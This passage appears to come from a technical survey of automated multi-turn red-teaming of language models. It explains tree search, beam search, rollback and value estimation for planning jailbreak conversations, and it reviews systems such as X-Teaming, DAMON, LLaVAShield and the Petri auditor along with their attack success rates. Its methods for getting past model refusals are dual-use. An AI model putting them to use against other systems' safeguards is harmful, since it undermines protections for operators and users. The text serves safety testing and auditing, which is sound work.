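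The tester can combine a stand-in with a smaller sample from the target, for example by treating the stand-in's forecast as a fixed number of observations. Suppose the stand-in hedges 60% of the time and the tester counts this as ten replies, six of them hedges. If the target then hedges in 6 of 20 real replies, the combined estimate is 12 out of 30, or 0.4. That is still too high, but A is the better opening only above 0.5, so the tester now correctly opens with B. The tester chooses the number ten by judging how closely the two models match, and can revise it after comparing their replies to the same prompts.

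### X-Teaming plans in phases

Automated testers often plan without predicting any particular reply. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to write 50 plans for each test goal before the target has replied. GPT-4o writes them in five sets of ten and reads the earlier plans so that later ones differ. Each plan divides the conversation into phases that lead from a neutral subject towards the goal. The system then picks ten plans at random and tries each in a conversation of up to seven turns.

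A second model writes each prompt from the current phase, the transcript and the judge's scores. The judge, also GPT-4o, rates every reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 counts as success. If the score stays the same or rises, the conversation moves on to the next phase. If it falls, the system rewrites the prompt and tries the same phase again, up to four times. The system samples these replies from the real target and keeps only the best attempt in the history it continues from. If the phases run out before the turns do, the planning model reads the conversation and adds more phases, but it may not change the earlier ones.

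X-Teaming fixes the general course of a conversation in advance and adapts the wording to the target's replies. In an explicit simulation, the tester would instead write out possible replies or assign probabilities to them, then compare the follow-ups to each. A plan in phases contains no such forecasts, so the tester cannot compute a Brier score for it or use it to compare the expected value of two openings. The first sign that one of the plan's assumptions has failed is a lower score from the judge.

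X-Teaming had a success rate of 94.3% on GPT-4o and 98.1% on DeepSeek V3. The same judge guided the conversations and determined which had succeeded, although a separate classifier matched its verdicts 84.5% of the time. Rahman and colleagues contrast their use of real replies with "self-talk" methods such as ActorAttack, in which a model invents the target's replies while preparing the prompts. ActorAttack had a lower success rate than X-Teaming on GPT-4o, at 84.5%, but a slightly higher one on Llama 3 70B, at 85.5% to 84.9%. The two systems differ in too many other ways for these figures to isolate the effect of using real replies.

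The ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, come closer to answering that. Rahman and colleagues ran them on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks.

| What they varied | Settings and success rates |
|---|---|
| Number of plans (seven turns, no rewriting) | 10 plans: 70.7%; 40 plans: 97.6%; 50 plans: no further gain |
| Number of turns (ten plans, no rewriting) | 2 turns: 19.5%; 8 turns: 92.7%; 10 turns: 87.8% |
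| Rewrites allowed (ten plans, seven turns) | None: 70.7%; 1: 92.7%; 2: 97.6%; 3 or 4: 90.2% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of behaviours out of 41, so the fall from 97.6% to 90.2% is a difference of three behaviours, which is weak evidence that extra rewrites do harm.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gain from more plans to the variety of strategies, but the experiment can't separate variety from repetition, because 40 plans also mean up to four times as many conversations as ten. If each batch of ten had an independent 70.7% chance on every behaviour, four batches would succeed on 99.3% of them, which is more than the system achieved. Some behaviours are harder than others, so repeating the same ten plans would presumably gain less than this.

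The rewriting result is better evidence because every rewrite uses one of the seven turns, so the rise from 70.7% to 92.7% did not come from a higher limit on calls to the target. It suggests that reacting to a bad reply works better than continuing with the plan. The ablations in the main text do not include a version without the planning model or one that never adds phases, so they do not show how much the advance planning contributes, or whether revising the plan adds anything to rewriting individual prompts.

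### The "world model" in Better Red Teaming

In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In a red-team conversation, the uncertain part of the next state is the target's reply. Chen and colleagues say their system, Better Red Teaming, uses a language model as a world model to predict state transitions and simulate long-term outcomes. This sounds like the lookahead described earlier.

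The paper's account of the search shows that the model, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, instead writes a test prompt from a goal and a style instruction. A judge assesses whether the prompt succeeds, and Monte Carlo tree search, which the next section explains, uses the result to decide which prompts to develop further. The fine-tuning rewards the model for following the style instruction and producing varied text.

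The term "world model" is defensible in a narrow sense. If the state is the current draft of a prompt and the action is an instruction to change it, the model does produce the next state. But that state is the tester's own draft and includes no forecast of the target's reply. The evaluation fits this reading, since neither of its two measures compares a predicted reply with a real one. Chen and colleagues measured how often the model followed instructions (71% to 94% of the time, depending on the instruction and the judge) and how varied its output was.

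The results are therefore evidence about writing and searching over prompts. On Vicuna 7B, the full system succeeded 90.0% of the time with an average of 14.1 queries, compared with 67.5% and 16.8 queries for TAP, an earlier tree-based method. But on GPT-4 Turbo, TAP did slightly better, succeeding 45.6% of the time compared with 45.1% for the full system.

Without fine-tuning, success on Vicuna fell from 90.0% to 51.8% and the average number of queries rose to 25.4, so the quality of the prompt-writing model matters a great deal. Removing the tree search reduced success to 0.0%, but this drop is a poor measure of what searching adds. Simply asking Vicuna for the harmful content succeeded 20.0% of the time, so the version without tree search had probably lost more than its search.

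### How prediction errors accumulate

Suppose a tester correctly predicts the kind of reply 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of predicting four replies in a row is

$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$

If a red teamer has an 80% chance of predicting each reply correctly, independent of the others, the chance of predicting every reply is 64% over two turns and about 11% over ten. A long script that depends on every reply being as predicted will therefore usually fail somewhere, even when each prediction is fairly reliable.

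Assuming that predictions are independent is convenient but often wrong, because a tester may understand some targets much better than others. Suppose the predictions are always right for half of all targets and right 60% of the time for the other half. The average accuracy is 80%, but the average probability of four correct predictions in a row is 56%, compared with 41% if every prediction independently had an 80% chance of being right. Testers should therefore measure success over whole sequences as well as single turns. After the first wrong prediction, the tester needs to replace the later ones, because they assumed a reply the target didn't give.

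Some of the missing 20% may be unavoidable, because even a tester who knew the target's exact probabilities could predict its reply to opening A correctly only 70% of the time. The tester can handle this by preparing a follow-up for each likely reply and planning again once the real one arrives. The tester then needs good forecasts mainly for the next turn, and forecasts for later turns only have to be accurate enough to rank the candidate prompts correctly.

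There is also a limit on how much errors in the probabilities can distort the value of a plan. Suppose that at every turn, for any group of possible replies, the forecast probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. If the final score lies between 0 and 1 and $T$ turns remain, then

$|\hat{V}(s) - V(s)| \le T\epsilon$

where $\hat{V}(s)$ is the value calculated from the forecasts and $V(s)$ is the true value of the same plan. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and four turns, the estimate could be off by as much as 0.20. That is a worst case, but the two openings in the worked example differed by only 0.08.

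A tester who always sends the prompt with the highest estimated success rate will repeatedly get worse results than predicted, even if the estimates are unbiased overall. Suppose ten prompts each succeed 20% of the time, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 35%. Sending a few lower-ranked prompts as well gives a fairer check of the estimates and can reveal good prompts whose success rates were underestimated.

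### Evidence on opponent modelling

The most direct evidence on how well language models can predict another agent comes from Xie and colleagues, who had models play a hide-and-seek game with two possible moves. The seeker wins a round if the two players' moves match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were algorithms that followed known rules, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each move and, for some opponents, the belief behind it. They could therefore score a model's play, its forecasts and its account of the opponent's beliefs separately.

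A model can play well and still predict poorly. Training on examples of good moves improved the play of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, against the opponent it had trained on. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 for a constant forecast. Xie and colleagues point out that in this game every forecast on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same best move. The choice between openings A and B has a similar threshold, so a high success rate does not show that a tester's predictions were accurate.

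Training directly on the probabilities worked much better, provided that the model also received the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for the constant forecast. On a new set of matches, withholding those details from the trained model raised its error from 0.012 to 0.052. Training it further with the details removed from half the examples reduced its error when it didn't have them, though not for every opponent. Red teamers therefore have reason to record the target's version and settings wherever possible, and to test the predictor without them if they won't be available in the real test.

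GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar difficulty. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it identified the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. Its own estimates of those beliefs were less accurate than a constant estimate. Asking it to write down the opponent's belief before making a forecast did not reliably help. This gives testers reason to be wary of relying on a planning model's written reasoning, although a two-move game against an algorithm differs greatly from a conversation with a chatbot.

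In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a conversation. A defending model talks to an attacker that already knows part of a secret, and tries to mislead it about the rest. To do this convincingly, the defender has to work out what the attacker knows, which Gemini 3 Pro got right less than half the time. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, only to estimate the attacker's knowledge raised its success at misleading the attacker from 13% to 41%. Training it only to mislead raised the accuracy of its estimates from 13% to 35%. Unlike in hide-and-seek, understanding the opponent and doing well against it improved together, probably because a false answer that contradicts what the attacker knows gives the defender away, so guessing is less likely to work.

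A training experiment in *Loyal Agents* (2026) also suggests that simulating an opponent can be useful. A simulated opponent reads an agent's reply and infers what private information it reveals. Removing this step from the training reward raised leakage from 19.04% to 41.63%. However, the simulation predicts what the opponent could infer rather than what it will say next.

*AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026) tested whether models can discover a hidden fact by asking questions, the skill a tester needs when the target's system prompt is unknown. In 439 games between six models from 2025, the model asking the questions won 13.4% of the time. In the free-form game, it won 3.5% of the time when it had to find out the secret. It won 21.9% of the time when it already had the secret and only needed the other side to confirm it, a task that measures persuasion more than inference.

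The second game was a version of Twenty Questions, and 41.3% of the games ended because the questioner broke a rule against guessing directly. The low win rate partly reflects this failure to follow instructions, but Qwen3-235B never broke the rule and still won only 28% of its games. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish more than 32,000 objects, although the other side could also answer "maybe". A revised version of *AIDG* no longer treats the gap between keeping a secret and extracting one as surprising. The side keeping the secret can usually decide each answer separately, while the questioner has to base every question on all the answers so far.

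## Choosing which conversations to continue

A tester who can predict replies and estimate the value of conversations still has to choose which ones to continue with the available calls. If the tester considers three prompts at each point and samples two replies to each, every conversation has six continuations. There are then 36 conversations after two turns, 216 after three and 1,296 after four. Generating all the four-turn conversations takes 1,554 calls to the target, including the calls for the earlier turns. A fifth turn would add 7,776 calls, and after ten turns there would be about 60 million conversations.

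The tester therefore has to leave most of the tree unexplored. Depth-first search, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are three ways of choosing which parts to visit.

### Depth-first search with rollback

In depth-first search, the tester follows one conversation at a time. After each reply, the tester either sends another prompt or rolls back. In the arithmetic example, a tester might open with the worksheet, get a firm correction, push once more and get a second correction. The tester could then roll back to the start and ask how carrying works instead. The search ends when the target agrees to 43 or the budget runs out.

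The tester has to decide when to give up on a branch, how far back to go, and what to change. Going back one turn preserves the earlier work but can't repair a bad opening. In Petri, a tool for automated audits, a language model makes these decisions as it reads the conversation. Jao and Lampinen point out that this model has to both write the prompts and judge for itself when a branch isn't working.

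A simple rule can replace that judgement. The system built by Novikova and colleagues keeps a turn only if it beats the best score so far, and has a limited number of retries. In their logs, the system rolled back about half of all attempts, and only 15–21% of rollbacks led directly to a turn it kept. Depending on the target, between 68% and 94% of the multi-turn conversations used up every retry.

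The rule seems too strict once a conversation has scored well. Conversations whose best score reached the top fifth of the scale without success later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked in the middle fifth. Novikova and colleagues suggest rolling back only when the score drops to the lowest range, or capping the score that a new turn has to beat, but they leave both ideas to future work. In their experiments, removing refused and other failed attempts from the transcript raised the success rate only when the tester kept a record of what had failed.

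### Beam search

Beam search follows several conversations at once. At each turn, the tester writes $k$ candidate prompts for each of the $b$ current conversations, sends them all, and scores the $bk$ results. The tester then keeps the $b$ best and discards the rest for good. A conversation kept at one turn can be dropped at the next if continuations of other conversations score higher.

Jao and Lampinen use $b = 4$, $k = 2$ and 12 turns, which takes 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 calls to the target. Following both candidates from every conversation for 12 turns would take 8,190. When they rank the candidates with a judge model, scoring adds three calls per candidate, or 288 per audit.

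The main decision is how to divide the calls between width and candidates. With eight calls per turn, a tester could continue eight conversations with one candidate each, but this discards nothing and amounts to running eight separate conversations. The tester could also continue one conversation with eight candidates, which is a greedy search that keeps only the best result at each turn. Settings between these extremes allow some comparison without relying entirely on one score.

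The tester also has to decide how to rank the candidates, although beam search can help even with a poor ranking. Beam search that kept candidates at random reached higher peak scores than a Petri audit with the same token budget (see the next section).

Some systems vary the number of conversations they keep. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes a breadth-first search that extends every surviving conversation by one turn before going deeper, and prunes low-scoring branches. If the tester prunes everything below a fixed score, too many branches to run can survive when the target is easy, and none when it is difficult. Keeping a fixed number of branches makes the amount of computation predictable.

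### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't return to a conversation that it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search keeps every conversation it has tried and repeatedly decides which one to examine next. Each iteration has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the beginning of the conversation, the search chooses one continuation after another until it reaches a point where it can try a new prompt.
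2. **Expansion.** The tester sends a new prompt and adds the reply to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** The tester plays the conversation forward from there, in what is called a rollout, and a judge scores the result.
4. **Backing up.** The search adds that score, and one visit, to the record of every conversation on the path back to the start.

The most common selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), introduced it for planning problems too large to solve exactly. At each point the search chooses the child with the highest value of

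$\text{UCT} = \bar{x} + c \sqrt{\dfrac{\ln N}{n}}$

where $\bar{x}$ is the child's mean score, $n$ is its number of visits and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is an exploration bonus, which is larger for children that the search has seldom visited. The tester sets its weight, $c$.

Suppose the parent has 10 visits and three children:

| Child | Visits | Mean score | Square root | Total with $c = 1$ | Total with $c = 0.2$ |
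|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.72 | 0.50 |

With $c = 1$ the search picks C, because one visit is little evidence that C is bad. With $c = 0.2$ it picks A, which has done best so far. The choice changes at about $c = 0.22$. If the search visits C with $c = 1$ and the rollout scores 0, C's mean falls to 0.1 and its total to just under 1.20, almost level with B. So UCT can return to a rarely visited branch and leave it again if the results are poor.

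The right value of $c$ depends on the scale of the scores. If the judge marked the same conversations out of 100, the means would be 40, 30 and 20, and a bonus of 1.52 would make no practical difference. A tester who takes $c$ from a paper should therefore check how that paper scaled its scores.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows. This gives little assurance to a tester who can run only 30 iterations. The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, where every pull costs money and the player wants high total winnings. A tester, by contrast, usually wants one good plan and doesn't mind low scores during the search. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT, though popular in Monte Carlo search, is unlikely to be the best choice for agents that plan one decision at a time.

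The tester must also decide how many iterations to run, how many children to allow per node, how long each rollout should be, and what to take from the finished tree. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) applies the method to ordinary conversations, in which an assistant plans its replies and a simulated user answers them. After the search, the assistant gives the reply with the highest estimated value. A red teamer may instead want the most successful conversation in the tree, even if most conversations with the same opening fail.

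### The search in LLaVAShield

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to produce unsafe text-and-image conversations for training a moderation model. An attacking model writes the prompts, and an evaluating model reads only the target's replies and rates their overall risk from 1 to 5.

For selection, they use a relative of UCT called PUCT. The score of a child $u$ with parent $v$ is

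$(1-\beta)\dfrac{Q(u)}{N(u)} + \beta \hat{B}(u) + a\,P(u)\dfrac{\sqrt{N(v)}}{1+N(u)}$

Here $Q(u)$ is the total of the scores backed up to $u$, and $N$ is the number of visits. $\hat{B}(u)$ is the best score found so far in any conversation that continues from $u$, and $P(u)$ is the score at $u$ itself, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the best score counts relative to the mean, and $a$ controls exploration.

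Including the best score suits a tester who needs only one successful conversation. With $\beta = 0.5$, and ignoring the exploration bonus, a child with a mean of 0.3 and a best score of 1 has a value of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for a child with a mean of 0.4 and a best score of 0.5. But the exploration bonus is proportional to the child's current score. If a rating of 1 becomes 0 on the new scale, as it does for rollouts, a child with the lowest rating gets no bonus, even if the search has rarely visited it.

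In the expansion step, the attacking model writes one prompt based on the goal, the conversation and the last score. If the target refuses, the attacking model can revise the prompt up to three times. After a fourth refusal, the turn gets the lowest rating. The system adds the new turn to the tree unless its prompt duplicates an existing one. Each conversation has at most two children.

The method allows rollouts of several turns, but Huang and colleagues set the length to one, so each rollout extends only one turn past the new reply. The system rescales the last rating, $s$, to $(s-1)/4$ and adds the result to the total of every conversation on the path. A rating of 4, for example, adds 0.75. The search stops at the first rating of 5, after 30 iterations, or when it reaches a time limit.

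Thirty iterations can add at most 30 turns to the tree. With two children per conversation, filling the first four turns would use all 30 (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), but a conversation can run to ten turns. The search can reach the later turns only by neglecting most of its early branches. An iteration takes two calls to the target if nothing is refused, but up to eight if the expansion and the rollout both use all their retries. A full search could take about 60 calls or as many as 240, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of how many calls a search makes.

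Huang and colleagues compared the tree search with a linear search on 60 harmful goals, with GPT-4o as both target and evaluator.

| Final rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear search | 21 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 28 | 3.22 |
| Tree search | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 46 | 4.62 |

The tree search reached the top rating on 77% of goals and the linear search on 47%, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether the two methods had equal budgets. If every goal had a 47% chance of reaching the top rating on each linear search, two searches would reach it on 72% of goals and three on 85%. Repeating the search would help less than this in practice, as with X-Teaming, but a few extra linear searches might still account for much of the difference.

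In 756 unsafe conversations from the search, average risk ratings rose until about turn six and then fluctuated, though few conversations reached the later turns. This is weak evidence for choosing a depth limit, because the sample includes only conversations that ended up unsafe.

### Searching over whole plans in DAMON

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *DAMON*, treat the task as a search for the best sequence of prompts. With $g$ for the goal, $\mathbf{q}$ for a sequence of prompts and $M$ for the target, the aim is

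$\mathbf{q}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{q}} R(g, \mathbf{q}, M)$

where $R$ is the judge's score for the conversation that results. Taken literally, this is a search for the best fixed plan. DAMON does adapt, but between conversations. It sends a complete sequence to the target, keeps the part before the first refusal, and has an attacking model replace the refused prompt with new ones in several ways. Each replacement becomes a branch. In its simulation step, DAMON then plays the rest of the plan to the end, whereas the search in LLaVAShield looks only one turn further.

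DAMON uses UCT with an exploration weight of 1 to choose which branch to revise next. The judge scores conversations from 1 to 5, so if DAMON uses the raw scores, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.25 with scores from 0 to 1. DAMON also prunes any branch in which the target refused nothing, even if the conversation scored poorly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues reason that a low-scoring conversation without refusals has drifted from the original goal and that further revision is unlikely to bring it back.

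One ablation on HarmBench removed depth by allowing only one round of revision. The other removed breadth by drawing six candidates from a single strategy instead of several, and the reported result is for the strategy that did best.

| Success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.0% | 86.5% | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Without depth | 82.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 86.5% | 68.5% |
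| Without breadth | 78.0% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 68.5% |

Removing depth caused an average drop of 8.8 percentage points, and removing breadth caused a drop of 8.2. Reporting the best single strategy probably understates the value of breadth, since a tester wouldn't know in advance which strategy to pick. Stopping after one round probably reduces the number of conversations, so some of the gain from depth may come from extra attempts. Neither ablation replaces UCT with a simpler rule, such as revising a random branch, so the results don't show that the selection rule helps.

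DAMON had a higher success rate than six other methods in 14 of 15 combinations of target model and benchmark, though several margins were small. The exception was GPT-4o on HarmBench, where ActorAttack succeeded on 84.5% of requests and DAMON on 84.0%. On a sample of 20 of those requests, three human judges counted 17 successes for DAMON and 15 for ActorAttack.

DAMON and ActorAttack both averaged fewer than ten attempts per request. Zhang, Yin and colleagues count each judged result as one attempt, which for DAMON is a whole conversation. If each conversation had five prompts, nine attempts would take 45 calls to the target, compared with nine for a single-prompt method. DAMON can also make more than ten attempts within its limit of ten iterations, because each iteration can judge several conversations. It stores its revised prompts and reuses them on other targets, but this saves calls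 to the attacking model, not to the target.

### Trees of prompts and trees of conversations

Some tree searches never continue a conversation. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), for example, describes TAP as beam search over prompts. In each round, an attacking model rewrites each prompt in several ways. Before the rewrites reach the target, a filter removes any that have strayed from the goal. An evaluator then scores the target's replies from 0 to 10, and the prompts with the best scores go on to the next round. The search stops when a reply scores 10 or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

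Depth in this tree means the number of rewrites. The attacking model has the history of earlier versions, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. A success at depth five is therefore a single-prompt failure that anyone can retest with one call, whereas in a tree of conversations it would depend on five prompts and the four replies between them. The Monte Carlo search by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, also builds a tree of prompts.

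When Zhang, Yin and colleagues sent prompts that DAMON had found but left out the earlier turns, the success rate dropped substantially. A red teamer who reports such a failure therefore needs to save the whole transcript, including the target's replies, because sending the same prompts again may draw different replies and lead to a different conversation.

DAMON falls between the two groups because it rewrites prompts but sends them as part of a conversation. Its depth is the number of revision rounds, and a single round can add several turns. Comparing depths between papers therefore requires checking what each paper counts.

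### How a search goes wrong

A tree can have many branches but only a few distinct ideas. "Is it 43?" and "The answer is 43, right?" are different prompts, but the target will probably respond to them in the same way. If a beam holds four conversations that each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% when their results are independent, but only 20% when they are so similar that they all succeed or fail together. UCT doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps a separate visit count for each near-duplicate and so gives each one its own exploration bonus.

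Removing exact duplicates still leaves reworded prompts in the tree. A tester can group similar prompts before sending them, or limit how many of the conversations they keep come from the same parent. Similar conversations also make successes harder to count. Huang and colleagues kept several successful paths for some goals, which makes sense for training data, but two paths from the same tree may differ only in their last turn. An evaluator who counts them as separate failures would overstate how many weaknesses the search found.

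Pruning can also discard a conversation that starts slowly. In the earlier example with partial credit, a beam of width one, ranked by current score, would make the same mistake as the greedy tester, keeping the worksheet (opening A) and dropping the question about carrying (opening B). A width of two would keep both, but in a longer search the slow conversation might have to survive many rounds of pruning before its advantage appeared.

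This risk is real because Novikova and colleagues found that scores are only a rough guide to later success. When they compared a random turn that led to later success with one that didn't, the score ranked the two correctly with a probability between 0.59 and 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5, which is chance, on their other benchmark. A tester can reduce the risk by waiting a few turns before pruning or by reserving a place in the beam for a randomly chosen conversation. Guo and colleagues also prune trees of conversations, but to train an attacking model, as a later section explains.

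Another problem is that luck can make one prompt look better than others that are equally good. If a tester tries 20 prompts once each, and each has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

A lucky reply is still useful within the conversation. Once the target has hedged about the worksheet, the tester can keep that reply and send the follow-up, which succeeds half the time. But when the tester sends the same two prompts from the start, they succeed only 18.5% of the time, because the target usually corrects the worksheet instead of hedging. The 18.5% figure measures how well the plan works, since the 50% figure covers only conversations that have already gone well.

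The way a tester builds the tree can hide this difference. In LLaVAShield's search, each child is a prompt and one reply. Returning to that child explores new continuations of the same reply, so its mean score doesn't measure how often the prompt would produce that reply again. To measure the prompt, the tester needs to sample several replies and record them as separate branches under it. The system in *RedTWIZ* (2025) sorts replies into classes and branches on the classes, which keeps the number of branches manageable.

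The formula for backing up scores also affects how much one lucky result changes a conversation's score. One complete success in ten visits adds at most 0.1 to the mean, and later failures reduce that gain. A search that backs up the best score instead would raise it to 1, and later failures couldn't lower it. *MUSE* (2025), covered in a later section, uses UCT and keeps visit counts and values for each point in the tree.

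Huang and colleagues largely avoid chance during the search by running the target at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. This makes successes easier to reproduce but doesn't show how often they would occur in a product that samples its replies. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0.8 and stopped at the first success. In both cases, estimating how often the plan works would require rerunning it from the first prompt, with the target's normal settings and without rollback.

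## Estimating where a conversation is heading

A search has to choose which conversations to continue before it is clear how any of them will end. The judge's current score is the easiest guide, but it measures what the target has already done. As the worksheet example showed, a conversation that scores well now can be less likely to succeed than one that starts slowly.

Early in a conversation, there may be little for any score to measure. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, compare two conversations that both begin with preventing vehicle theft. For four turns, their forecasting system rated the risk in each at 0.11 or less. At turn five, one conversation began to turn the earlier answers into an account of weaknesses, and its risk rose to 0.85, only one turn before the target gave an unsafe reply.

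The tester needs to estimate the conversation's value, which the Bellman equations define as the expected score from that point on. The tester can do this by playing out the rest of the conversation, asking a model for a forecast, or learning from earlier conversations whose outcomes are known.

### Playing the conversation forward

To estimate value by playing forward, the tester continues the conversation to its last turn with the usual kind of prompts, records the score, and repeats this several times from the same point. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the value under those prompts. The tester needs no theory of how the target behaves, because the real target supplies every reply.

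The drawback of rollouts is the number of calls they take. In a beam search with eight candidates per turn and a limit of 12 turns, each candidate's rollout takes 11 further calls at the first turn, ten at the second, and so on. One rollout per candidate therefore adds 8 × 66 = 528 calls to the 96 that the search already makes. A single rollout is also too few to estimate a conversation's chance of success, because it will usually fail whether that chance is 20% or 5%. With 64 rollouts per candidate, the standard error for a 20% chance falls to 5 percentage points, but the rollouts then take almost 34,000 calls.

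Jao and Lampinen describe this method as an alternative to their own but leave testing it to future work. They also suggest a compromise where the tester ranks most candidates using an estimate that takes little compute, and runs rollouts only for those with similar estimates.

### Asking for a forecast

Forecasting a target's behaviour requires no further calls to the target. Jao and Lampinen give the transcript to Claude Opus 4.8 and ask how strongly it expects the target to show the behaviour in the coming turns. Their ordinary judge sees the same transcript but rates only the replies so far. They instruct the forecasting model to rely on the target's replies and not on how hard the tester is pushing, because pressure doesn't predict the behaviour when the target keeps refusing. They ask for the forecast three times and take the median.

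Lin and colleagues trained a dedicated forecaster, RECAST, that also works from text alone. If $t^{*}$ is the turn with the first unsafe reply, RECAST estimates

$\pi_t(h) = P(t^{*} - t = h \mid \text{transcript up to turn } t)$

for each number of turns $h$ up to a chosen horizon, plus the probability that nothing unsafe happens within it. The probabilities inside the horizon add up to a risk score, and RECAST gives a warning when this passes a threshold. To make the forecast, it compares the latest turn with the recent ones and with a longer memory of the conversation, and also tracks how these comparisons change from turn to turn.

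The training data consisted of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. With a horizon of three turns, RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. In conversations of eight turns or more, it caught 93.2% of failures, but the false alarm rate was 19.3%, compared with 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns.

Forecasts become less accurate further ahead. When Lin and colleagues extended RECAST's horizon from one turn to five, its average timing error rose from 0.17 to 0.43 turns. Its negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened, rose from 0.18 to 0.64. Part of the increase in this penalty comes from the number of possible outcomes, which grows from two to six. Giving every outcome equal probability would score 0.69 with a one-turn horizon and 1.79 with a five-turn horizon, so relative to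 that baseline, RECAST lost less accuracy than the raw figures suggest.

These results are hard to apply to red teaming because RECAST learned to tell attacks from harmless conversations. A tester's branches are all attempts to bring out the same behaviour, and the tester needs to know which is most promising. A forecaster that rated them all high risk could be useful to a defender, but it wouldn't help the tester choose.

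### Learning a value function

A learned value function is a model trained on earlier conversations to estimate the future score of a new one. *There are Levels to It* argued for this approach in 2025 because earlier multi-turn methods, it said, aimed only at immediate rewards. Its method pairs an attacking model with a critic, a second model that estimates the long-term score of a strategy. The reward at each turn is the harmfulness of the target's reply minus the harmfulness of the prompt, so a harmful reply to a harmless-looking prompt gets the highest reward.

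Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, apply the same idea to defence. They argue that scoring each reply separately ignores its consequences for later turns, and they train a critic to estimate the discounted future reward of a defending model's choices. If $Q(s, z)$ is the estimate for choice $z$ in state $s$, training moves it towards

$r + \gamma \, Q(s', z')$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next turn. This is temporal-difference learning. The critic can learn before a conversation ends, but while its estimates are still poor, it is learning partly from its own mistakes.

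Their critic is a single linear layer on top of a language model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor for harmful dialogue, gives a reason to use hidden states: they can contain information about what a model will write next that is not fully recoverable from the text. Its monitor predicts whether harmful text will begin within a short horizon. A tester needs to know whether such information also helps predict outcomes several turns ahead, which depend on prompts that nobody has written yet.

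### How Petri conducts an audit

Jao and Lampinen tested their method against Petri, the open-source auditing tool that the previous section gave as an example of depth-first search. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the first release, which came with 111 seed instructions, each a short description of a scenario to test. The current version has more than 170, according to *Inspect Petri* by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

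The tester in Petri is a language model called the auditor. It turns the seed into a scenario by writing the target's system prompt, inventing any tools the target is supposed to have, and sending the first message. After each reply from the target, it can send another message, make up the result of a tool call, roll back the conversation, or end it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that after a rollback, the target's input contains no trace of the abandoned branch, but the auditor's does.

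A judge model reads the whole transcript only after the conversation ends. Its scores come too late to guide the search, so the auditor decides whether to continue or roll back. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. It also rates the audit itself, including how realistic the scenario was.

Early auditors handled those decisions badly. When the target refused, they tended to repeat a similar request or press harder, which usually led to more refusals. Anthropic changed the instructions to encourage earlier rollback. In a pilot test with Claude Sonnet 4, giving the model extra time to reason made runs two to three times longer without a measurable improvement. The test was small and covered only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that longer reasoning helps an auditor choose better branches.

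### Backing up scores by hand

Jao and Lampinen call their learned value functions Value Probes. The training data come from earlier audits in which a judge scored the conversation from 0 to 1 after every turn. Each score reflects only the conversation up to that turn, so the first step is to convert the scores into values by working back from the end of each conversation.

Let $C(s)$ be the continuations that the earlier audit tried from conversation $s$. Jao and Lampinen use two formulas, one for each Bellman equation:

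$V_{\text{exp}}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \, \dfrac{1}{|C(s)|} \sum_{s' \in C(s)} V_{\text{exp}}(s')$

$V_{\text{max}}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{s' \in C(s)} V_{\text{max}}(s')$

The first estimate of a conversation's value adds the average value of its continuations, discounted by a factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, to its current score. The second uses the highest value instead of the average, with the same discount. If a conversation has no continuations, its value is its score.

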